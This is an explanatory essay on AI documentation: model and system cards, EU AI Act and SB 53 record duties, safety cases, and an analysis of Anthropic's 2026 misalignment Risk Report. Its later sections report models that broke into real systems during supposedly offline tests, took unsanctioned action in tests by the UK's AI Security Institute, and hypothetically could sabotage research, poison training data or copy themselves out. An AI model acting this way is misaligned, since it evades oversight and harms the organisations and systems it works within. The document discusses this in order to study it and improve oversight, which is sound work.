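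More recent proposals have specific fields to fill in, sometimes a great many. TechOps follows the documentation requirements of the EU AI Act. Yang and colleagues studied 240 popular AI projects, listed 217 items that documentation might include, and devised a score for how complete a document is. They weighted the items partly by how often projects already report them. The weights help a busy team decide what to fill in first, but if few projects explain why they released a model, that explanation will count for little in the score.

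### Reviewing a model card

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards, for a smile detector and a toxicity classifier, a model that scores online comments by how likely people are to find them toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed the classifier in 2017 and offered it to websites through its Perspective API. Suppose a forum for teenagers wants to use the classifier to hide abusive comments, and asks several reviewers to check the plan using only the card.

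| Reviewer's question | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| What is the model for? | Helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments |
| What should nobody use it for? | Moderation without a human, and judging particular people |
| What counts as toxic? | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that would probably drive someone out of a discussion |
| Who labelled the training data? | Crowdworkers, with no detail about them |
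| Does it treat comments about some groups worse? | Results for terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", for two versions of the model |
| Above what score should the forum hide a comment? | Nothing |
| How many harmless comments would it hide? | Nothing |
| Can people get past it by misspelling an insult? | Nothing |
| Why did Jigsaw think the first version was good enough to release? | Nothing |

The forum intended to hide comments automatically, so the lawyer can stop the plan after reading the second row. This is a success for a document of about one page. If the forum then adds human moderators, the social scientist might ask whether adult crowdworkers and teenagers agree about what is rude.

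The forum still can't set a threshold, because the card's only measure is pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Pinned AUC is the same probability, calculated on comments that mention one group mixed with a background sample of other comments. It is a reasonable way to compare groups, but it doesn't depend on the threshold. In the poison-filter example, thresholds A and B are settings of the same filter, so the AUC would be the same for both, even though A blocks far more harmless requests.

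The card does give reasons for some choices. Jigsaw left users' past behaviour out of the model to protect their privacy. A history of abuse might help identify the next abusive comment, so a security engineer would want to know how much this choice weakened detection, but the card gives no estimate. Mitchell and colleagues tested the model on artificial sentences because real comments about some groups contain a disproportionate amount of abuse, which would distort a comparison between groups. They acknowledge that the sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

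The card's ethical considerations section lists five values that guide Perspective API, including community and inclusivity, but doesn't identify anyone the model might harm. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes reorganising this section of the template around trustworthiness and risk management.

The results show that the first version did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some of its users had noticed, and that a later version was much fairer. The Perspective team explained its fixes in a separate publication, so the card shows how the model performed before and after them but not the decisions made in between. The template also has no place for a reviewer's objection and the team's answer, which a later proposal called FeedbackLogs is meant to provide.

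The smile detector's card is better on thresholds. It reports every result at a threshold of 0.5, and the reason given is that all four error rates fall between 0.04 and 0.14 there. That reason is statistical and doesn't address which errors matter more to users. One of the suggested uses is describing photographs to blind people, who may mind an invented smile more than a missed one, or the reverse. Both cards are short demonstrations, and a company's card for a product could include much more under the same headings. Even a perfect answer to every prompt would leave the last row of the table empty.

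### How system cards grew out of model cards

How a chatbot handles a dangerous request depends on filters, outside software and the user interface as well as on the model. Winecoff and Bogen note that components may behave differently once combined, and that researchers therefore recommend documenting the whole system, for example with a diagram of how its parts interact. In February 2022 Meta published a system card for the software that ranks posts on Instagram. Two months later OpenAI previewed the image generator DALL·E 2 and wrote that model cards and system cards had inspired its account of the risks. In 2023 OpenAI titled its document on GPT-4 a "system card".

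Model documentation soon became longer than the one to two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for model cards. Winecoff and Bogen cite the GPT-4 technical report as an example of documentation that can exceed 50 pages, written in dense language that suits AI researchers but may exclude other readers. In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Google still uses the name "model card", and its first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, had six pages.

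Most of the difference came from safety testing. Anthropic described tests of whether its models would help someone make a weapon, how they behaved when they could act on a computer, and whether they seemed to have hidden goals. Google summarised the model's training data, test scores, uses and limits under headings much like those in the original template. A lawyer could read Google's card in one sitting, but a security engineer would find little in it to challenge. The engineer would find much more in Anthropic's, but would need several days to review it.

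A later system card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, covers an image generator and begins its section on new safety challenges with the differences from the previous version. The new model makes more realistic pictures, so without safeguards it could produce more convincing deepfakes of real people and events. The card then describes the layers of protection, which check both the text of a request and the image. This order makes review easier for someone who knows the previous card, since they can go straight to what has changed, although a reviewer new to the product has to read both cards.

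A long system card can contain less information about training data than a datasheet does. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which rates the company's openness question by question, gave it a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired its data. The evidence was a sentence in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that named three broad sources: the public internet, partner companies, and people such as users and trainers. The datasheet template by Gebru and colleagues has about a dozen questions on collection alone, including whether people knew about it and whether they consented. A lawyer checking for privacy problems would need those answers, and the system card's sentence provides almost none of them.

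Yang and colleagues credit system cards with making social and ethical risks visible, but rate them low on comparability, below model cards, and describe them as mostly qualitative and expensive to maintain. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival format, so their ratings deserve some caution, but the complaint about comparability is plausible. When each company picks its own tests and headings, a reviewer can't easily tell whether one company's safeguards are weaker than another's or only described more frankly.

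A company may also decide not to write a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, according to a summary of press coverage by AllSides (2025). A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). That may have been a fair reason, but it was also a judgement about safety. Outsiders learned of it through a journalist, though a security engineer might have wanted to see the test results behind it.

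### A narrow card for a child-safety classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Platforms can recognise known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, while a classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image is likely to be abusive. This was the first model card for a CSAM classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit that makes free online safety tools.

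François and colleagues had called for such cards in April. They reported that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them. Buyers often can't find out whether a tool uses a classifier trained on confirmed abuse images or combines a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second method can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view. François and colleagues wanted the cards to give separate results for photographs and AI-generated images, and error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region.

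They also answered two objections to publishing. The first is that offenders could use a list of weaknesses to avoid detection. Borrowing an argument from computer security, they replied that offenders find weaknesses anyway and that a platform shouldn't depend on a single safeguard. The second is that the field has no standard test, partly because possessing the test images is illegal in most places. They replied that imperfect results are better than none, and suggested that trusted bodies keep a secure set of images and run developers' models on it.

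OpenAI's card provided much of the information requested. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card's detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, which helps a platform decide where to set its threshold and when to involve human reviewers. They called the sections on limitations and evaluation particularly valuable. The card also describes the classifier's architecture, categories, intended use and data. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for training and testing.

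The most troubling result is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. If the test images are typical, a platform that relied on the classifier would protect Black children much less than others. Because the card reports this gap, platforms can add other safeguards, whereas they couldn't know whether an undocumented tool had the same problem. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap but expect it to find the causes and show improvement. They also object to the categories, because American racial labels don't measure physical appearance.

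According to ROOST, the card also acknowledges that the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on a real platform. The difference is large for the poison filter, whose precision at threshold B is 12.4% in real traffic but would be 99.6% in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A company that used the test result to decide how many human reviewers to hire would hire far too few.

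These experts know the subject well, but they also have a stake in it. Mitchell helped invent model cards and had co-written the April appeal. François, another co-author of both articles, is the president of ROOST, whose review tool worked with the classifier from its launch. They judged the card as readers, and a platform changing its threshold or staffing because of the card would be stronger evidence. Still, their reasons are specific enough for others to check. The card's narrow scope makes this easier, since it covers one model with one job and the main errors are easy to define.

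The section "How we selected the launch classifier" in OpenAI's card has no counterpart among the nine sections of the original template. A reviewer should read it early to find out which other versions OpenAI considered and whether any had a smaller racial gap.

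## Records that laws and official standards require

A company can leave any field of a voluntary template blank, but laws are harder to ignore, and some now require reasons as well as descriptions. Their deadlines have moved, so a reviewer in December 2026 has to know which records are already required and which a company can still put off.

### Technical documentation for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must write technical documentation for it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine items that this documentation must contain. The second includes the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet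 the Act's requirements. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, and the provider must explain why its performance measures suit the system. If the poison filter fell under these rules, someone would have to sign the report of the test on 400 requests that the team's own staff wrote.

Annex IV doesn't require the provider to list the options it rejected or to report disagreement, so a file can cover all nine items and still include only the winning side's reasons.

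The file is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, organisations that check certain products before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write the file before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and present it "in a clear and comprehensive form". Smaller companies may use a simplified version. The European Union's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Neither article gives the public access.

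These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date need a file only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to write a file.

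The amended Act also lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documentation through the market surveillance authority. They are entitled to it "in accessible language", so a provider that writes only for engineers may have to explain the same material again later.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2025 as their start date and August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing them. A company can sign the Code of Practice to show that it complies, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only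 the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that marks the intended readers of each field. They are the AI Office (the Commission's unit for supervising these models), national authorities, and downstream providers, which build products on the model. In the "Decision rationale" field, the developer describes in about 200 words how and why it made its key design choices in training. This field is intended only for the AI Office and national authorities, so a company that builds a counselling app on the model will learn the model's intended uses but not the reasons behind its training. The company can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The developer normally has 14 days to answer and can still protect its trade secrets.

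The authorities, too, must request the information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. Developers must update the form when the information changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

Developers of the most advanced models have to write a second, much more demanding document. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the experts who chaired the drafting expected the extra rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these companies write a Safety and Security Model Report and give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact it only where national security law requires.

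The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. It must also cover assumptions, uncertainties and the limits of the safeguards, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are especially useful to reviewers from other fields. For example, a clinician who can't interpret a test score can still recognize a dangerous answer about medicine.

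A company acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version containing the justification and the account of the decision, so only the evidence can arrive after the launch. The company must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or the addition of new tools. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Every update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why.

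| What a reviewer needs | Annex IV | Model Documentation Form | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | For key design choices and trade-offs | For key choices in training | For accepting the risks |
| Rejected options | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Assumptions | Required | Required | Required, with uncertainties |
| Dissent | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who decided | Signatures on test reports only | Not required | How the company decided |
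| What would reopen the decision | A monitoring plan only | Not required | Required |

Under a weaker duty in the same chapter, companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they may leave the information scattered and compile it when the AI Office asks. They could therefore write down their reasons after making the decisions. Companies must publish a summary of the Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

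### Four roles and what each needs to read

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, concentrates on this measure because it most needs clarification. The Code describes who might hold each role but doesn't specify which documents each role needs. The poison-filter record gives some idea of those needs, although one filter would be a small part of a Model Report.

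| Role | Who might hold it | What they would need from the poison-filter record |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee | The 75 harmful requests a day that get through, the two engineers' dissent, and what would reopen the decision |
| Ownership | The head of research or of product | The rejected options, the deadline, and every issue that still needs an answer |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | The test results with their ranges, the untested assumptions, and the monthly count that triggers a review |
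| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Dated versions, sign-offs, reviewers' comments, and the test data |

The board committee could do its job with one page, but the auditor would need to read what people wrote as they worked to check whether the company followed its own process.

The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. This independence does little good if the executive reads only summaries by the head of product. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give these roles resources that include access to information. For asynchronous review, this access should cover the test results and the comments as well as the final text.

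### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. ZwillGen, a law firm, explains that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

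Anyone can read these documents, which makes SB 53 more open than the EU's rules. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53's content requirements are looser. According to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025), the bill doesn't prescribe standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, which are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large developer must give reasons for changing its framework, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the Model Report's detailed justification for releasing a particular model.

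*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the version agreed at the time, the act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and to give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states disagree on key definitions and on scope, so a developer can't assume that its California documents will meet the requirements in New York or Illinois.

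### Voluntary standards from NIST and ISO

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has no legal force of its own. It calls for "effective challenge" of design decisions, an idea from banking, where American regulators wanted qualified people to question the models that banks relied on. The guidance that myctrl.tools reproduces suggests methods including model audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and "lines of defense", in which separate teams handle development, risk management and auditing. The guidance acknowledges that separate teams may be impractical for small organisations.

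The same guidance lists things to document, such as test methods, results, and whether staff share enough information to avoid repeating failed designs. It doesn't list the challenges themselves, so a company could follow the guidance and still have no record of who objected to a threshold or how the objection was answered.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The organisation must also justify including or leaving out each of the standard's controls. That is useful to a compliance officer, but a certificate applies to the management system rather than individual decisions, so a reviewer still has to read the record of a decision to judge its reasons.

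### TechOps

In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the AI Act's list into forms that a team could fill in. They designed three templates, one each for data, models and applications, so that each team could document its own work and link to the rest. Each version stays fixed once written, so a later reader can reconstruct what the file contained on a given day.

Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates in response to users' feedback, then tried them on three real examples: a set of skin-tone labels for customers' photographs, a model that finds a person's outline in a photograph, and a system that monitors construction sites for danger. The documentation for the labels shows that most of the customers had light skin. The documentation for the outline model reports that it works well regardless of gender and skin tone but less well for some body shapes. Even for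 those shapes, the average error was smaller than the typical error of a trained person taking measurements. A social scientist could use this record without knowing how the model works, because it gives the size of the gap and a typical human error to compare it with. Lucaj and colleagues warn that small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of a system, so developers should probably test the whole product too.

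The users' feedback came from interviews with 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry. Eight complained about having to repeat information across templates, and seven worried that the forms would overwhelm someone with a single task. Lucaj and colleagues colour-coded the fields that draw on another template and added notes linking each legal requirement to the technical work it concerns. The notes were needed because only the two legal researchers knew about the Act's documentation requirements. Two people didn't see why they should document hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains.

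Developers would mainly record what software could log automatically as they coded, according to the interviews. Automatic logging would work for test scores and version numbers, but code rarely contains the rationale that Annex IV requires. None of the 15 interviewees worked for a regulator or a notified body, and the study didn't measure whether the templates helped readers find mistakes. Lucaj and colleagues recommend that people from several disciplines meet to review the templates at each stage, which suggests that the templates hadn't fully closed the gap between lawyers and engineers.

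### Better records or compliance text

Supporters of legal duties argue that some readers can't do their jobs without these records. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes the documentation form because regulators need the information to monitor compliance, and downstream providers need it to build their products and meet their own obligations. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers expect SB 53 to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use in future rules. Legal duties also set a deadline for writing the records, so a team that must justify a release before launch can't put off recording its reasons until afterwards.

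Critics expect companies to write the required records mainly to satisfy the law. While the EU Code was being drafted, some in industry objected that reporting every six months would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents, and wanted updates only when a model's risks had changed. The final Code keeps the six-month rule but waives it for a model whose capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, which seems a reasonable answer to the objection.

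Others think the laws are too weak to prevent box-ticking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments, but objects that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. A developer held to its own commitments also has a reason to word them loosely, since vague commitments are harder to break. Lucaj and colleagues report that companies often leave documentation to legal teams, whose language and priorities differ from those of the companies' own developers. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a reviewer who wants to know which commitments governed a release has to compare two documents.

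Direct evidence is scarce, but Ofcom's review of online companies' risk assessments is a partial test, because British law required those assessments. The companies wrote what the law demanded, but most of the assessments didn't name the person responsible, which a reviewer needed to know. Still, Ofcom could find this omission only because the documents existed and someone read them.

The EU may not have enough staff to read these documents. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that the unit's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. The AI Office can now test a suspicious document when it inspects a company that builds AI systems on its own general-purpose models. Under the EU's amended rules, officials can ask the company's staff to explain the document aloud and can record the answers. If the engineers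 can't explain a rationale they supposedly wrote, the officials will have good reason to doubt it.

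## Written safety arguments and company risk reports

The EU's Code of Practice makes developers of the most advanced AI models justify the risks they accept. Operators of oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have written such justifications, called safety cases, for decades, and AI companies have begun to use the method in their risk reports.

### Claims, evidence and the links between them

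A safety case begins with a top claim about what is safe, for which use and under which conditions. The writer divides this claim into subclaims that would together establish it, and keeps dividing until each subclaim can rest on evidence such as a test result. The writer also explains why the subclaims at each step should be enough.

Often only a specialist can judge whether a subclaim is true, but any careful reader can ask whether the claim it supports would follow from it. If the argument needs every subclaim, a clinician who refutes one defeats the whole argument without mastering the rest. If several subclaims independently support the same conclusion, refuting one only weakens the argument. The author should therefore make clear whether each subclaim is necessary or is one of several independent supports.

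Goal structuring notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a way to draw such an argument as a diagram. In GSN a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Here is a small case for the poison filter at threshold B.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | G1: At threshold B, the assistant gives poisoners acceptably little help |
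| Context | Rounded rectangle | English text only, about 500 harmful requests a day |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Count the harmful requests that get past both the filter and the model |
| Goal | Rectangle | G2: The filter blocks at least 80% of harmful requests |
| Solution | Circle | A test on 400 harmful requests, with a likely range of 81% to 88% |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a diamond below it | G3: The model refuses at least 80% of the harmful requests that the filter misses |

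If G2 and G3 are true, at most 20 of the 500 harmful requests get an answer each day (500 × 0.2 × 0.2). The diamond means nobody has supplied the evidence for G3 yet. A lawyer who knows nothing about filters can see the diamond and ask for the test. A reviewer who checks the context will find that the team's estimate of harmful requests goes up to 770 a day, which would raise the maximum from 20 to 31 answers a day.

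A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail. In a 2015 report on "eliminative argumentation", John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguished defeaters by whether they target a claim, the evidence or the inference between them. A security engineer might target the claim G2 by writing that someone has published a wording that usually gets past the filter. The familiar objection that the team's own staff wrote the test requests targets the evidence. The objection that a poisoner can keep trying targets the inference, because G2 and G3 are about single requests and could both be true while G1 is false.

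The author has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. The 2021 version of the GSN standard lets people draw these challenges next to the elements they dispute, so a later reader of the case can see each doubt and whether anyone has dealt with it.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

AI companies mostly write their safety arguments as prose with numbered headings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the kind of case that the company's policy would require for more dangerous models. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain, with evidence, how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Producing 60 pages took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment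 Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is about three times as long. Its misalignment section covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The section is about the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that later leads to catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself to outside computers.

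Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears in conditions so narrow that testing could miss them. The total is the sum of the risks from known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment, and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. Each of those terms is a product:

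risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Eight numbered claims follow, offered as reasons to believe that the terms are small or that the sum leaves out nothing important. thezvi publicly examined all eight.

| Claim | Anthropic's rating | thezvi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Agrees for now, but doubts the value of the evidence |
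| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Reasonable, if only catastrophes count |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Agrees, but doubts some of the arguments |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low | Probably true, but weakly argued |
| 5. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Sceptical of several steps |
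| 6. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Disagrees |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Yes | Disagrees |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low | Would guess the same, but doesn't find it obvious |

"Covert capabilities" are, roughly, the skills a model would need to plan or act against its developers without their noticing. Claim 1 is important because much of the later reasoning treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. A reviewer with only one afternoon could spend it on the roughly nine pages that defend Claim 1.

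The numbered claims improve on Anthropic's earlier practice. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had headings such as "Claim 1: Prior expectations", which only names a topic. The August headings are full sentences that a reader can disagree with.

### What outside readers could and couldn't check

Critics have made good use of this kind of structure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed one step in the argument of an earlier Anthropic report, on Mythos Preview: the claim that Anthropic's tests would probably have caught the model if it had been coherently misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR reviewed only the misalignment section of the August report.

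Some of the best objections require no training in machine learning, so a lawyer could follow them. thezvi rejects Claim 6 because a company is unlikely to have contained pervasive misalignment that it never noticed. Anthropic could reply that some safeguards, such as limits on what a model can access, work even if no one detects a problem.

thezvi also noticed that Claim 8 conflicts with Anthropic's comments on its overall rating. Anthropic rated the total risk of misalignment "low", but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment alone at "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Perhaps Anthropic was using "low" more loosely in Claim 8, but it gives no strict definitions that would settle the matter.

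The lack of definitions causes more trouble when a conclusion depends on several steps. Part of Claim 5 depends on four: a misaligned model would make many harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the catastrophe. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which few people would call "likely". Each step would have to be more than about 84% likely for the conclusion to be more likely than not. Anthropic may well believe the steps are much more likely than that, but an outsider can't tell from the wording.

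Readers also need to know whether the supporting arguments share a weakness. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" rating in Claim 3 with four subclaims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a test misses a quarter of misaligned models but never flags an aligned one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 6%. Passing a second test of the same quality would lower it to about 1.5% if the two tests' failures were independent. If both tests miss the same models, because those models can recognise a test, the chance stays at about 6%. thezvi thinks that such recognition undermines Anthropic's tests more than the company allows. The two subclaims thezvi found hardest to judge concern Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models and the details of its training, neither of which outsiders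 can inspect.

The limitations section gives four ways the argument might fail. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful. These are defeaters, though the section doesn't call them that. Stronger covert capabilities would bear on Claim 1, and the possibility of sudden change weakens the inference from older models to newer ones. But the four appear on pages 67 and 68, about forty pages after the argument for Claim 1 begins, so a reader who stops at the claims won't see them. thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes several objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. A diagram with the defeaters attached to the claims would at least make it easier to notice when this happens.

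### From "very low" to "low"

The report's most widely covered finding was the new misalignment rating. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its April report on Mythos Preview. In August it changed the rating to "low". Because the ratings have no numbers attached, readers can tell that Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose, but not by how much.

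Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution after several cybersecurity incidents, not because of the eight claims. It thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. In tests in late July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and ran the same challenge 122 times. In ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real targets, and most of those actions came from Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, points out that cyberattacks have no chapter or rating of their own, even though they influenced the report more than anything else. A security engineer would have to piece together the reason for the new rating from other chapters and the appendices.

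Raising the rating was sensible, because an argument can be wrong in ways its authors haven't thought of. But a reviewer is left unsure what would lower the rating again, since refuting or strengthening any one claim might not change it.

The incidents also bear on whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour in time. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three security tests that were supposed to be offline. thezvi objected that Anthropic had found these cases only through a retrospective search, after trouble at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Claim 5 mainly concerns ordinary internal use, and these were tests, so they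 don't refute it. But the fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months, and monitoring has to be much quicker than that to stop a catastrophe.

Readers with less time than thezvi had more basic problems with the report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said that the report covered two categories of risk and that misalignment belonged to "Threat Model 2", which it described as covering "smaller hazards". The report's table of contents lists misalignment as "Autonomy threat model 1", and Anthropic included it because it could contribute to a catastrophe. Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the mistake. A compliance officer who relied on either article would have classified a catastrophic risk as a minor one. Even the number of threat models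 varied between readers: thezvi counted three, and the security blogger counted four by splitting chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. The confusion is understandable, because the report numbers its threat models, pathways, claims and sections separately.

### Internal review at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI divides its safety argument between two documents. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, which protections exist, how well they work, and what risk remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from different parts of the company. The group can ask for more evidence and recommends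 what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, staff must write what the framework calls a "safety case", showing that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before an external launch. The company extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework's previous version gave the company's AGI Safety Council as an example of a governance body that might review its plans.

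OpenAI's division of the work suits reviewers from different fields. A biologist can challenge the conclusion that a model is below the threshold, and a security engineer can challenge the safeguards. Neither has to read the other's document closely. OpenAI is also clearer about who makes the final decision. But neither company promises to publish its reviewers' objections, so outsiders can tell that a review was required but not whether anyone disagreed.

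### The Nimrod Review and the replies to it

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had covered fire in that part of the aircraft but badly underestimated the risk.

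Haddon-Cave traced the failure to the assumption that the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. The people writing the case therefore treated the work as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could cause harm.

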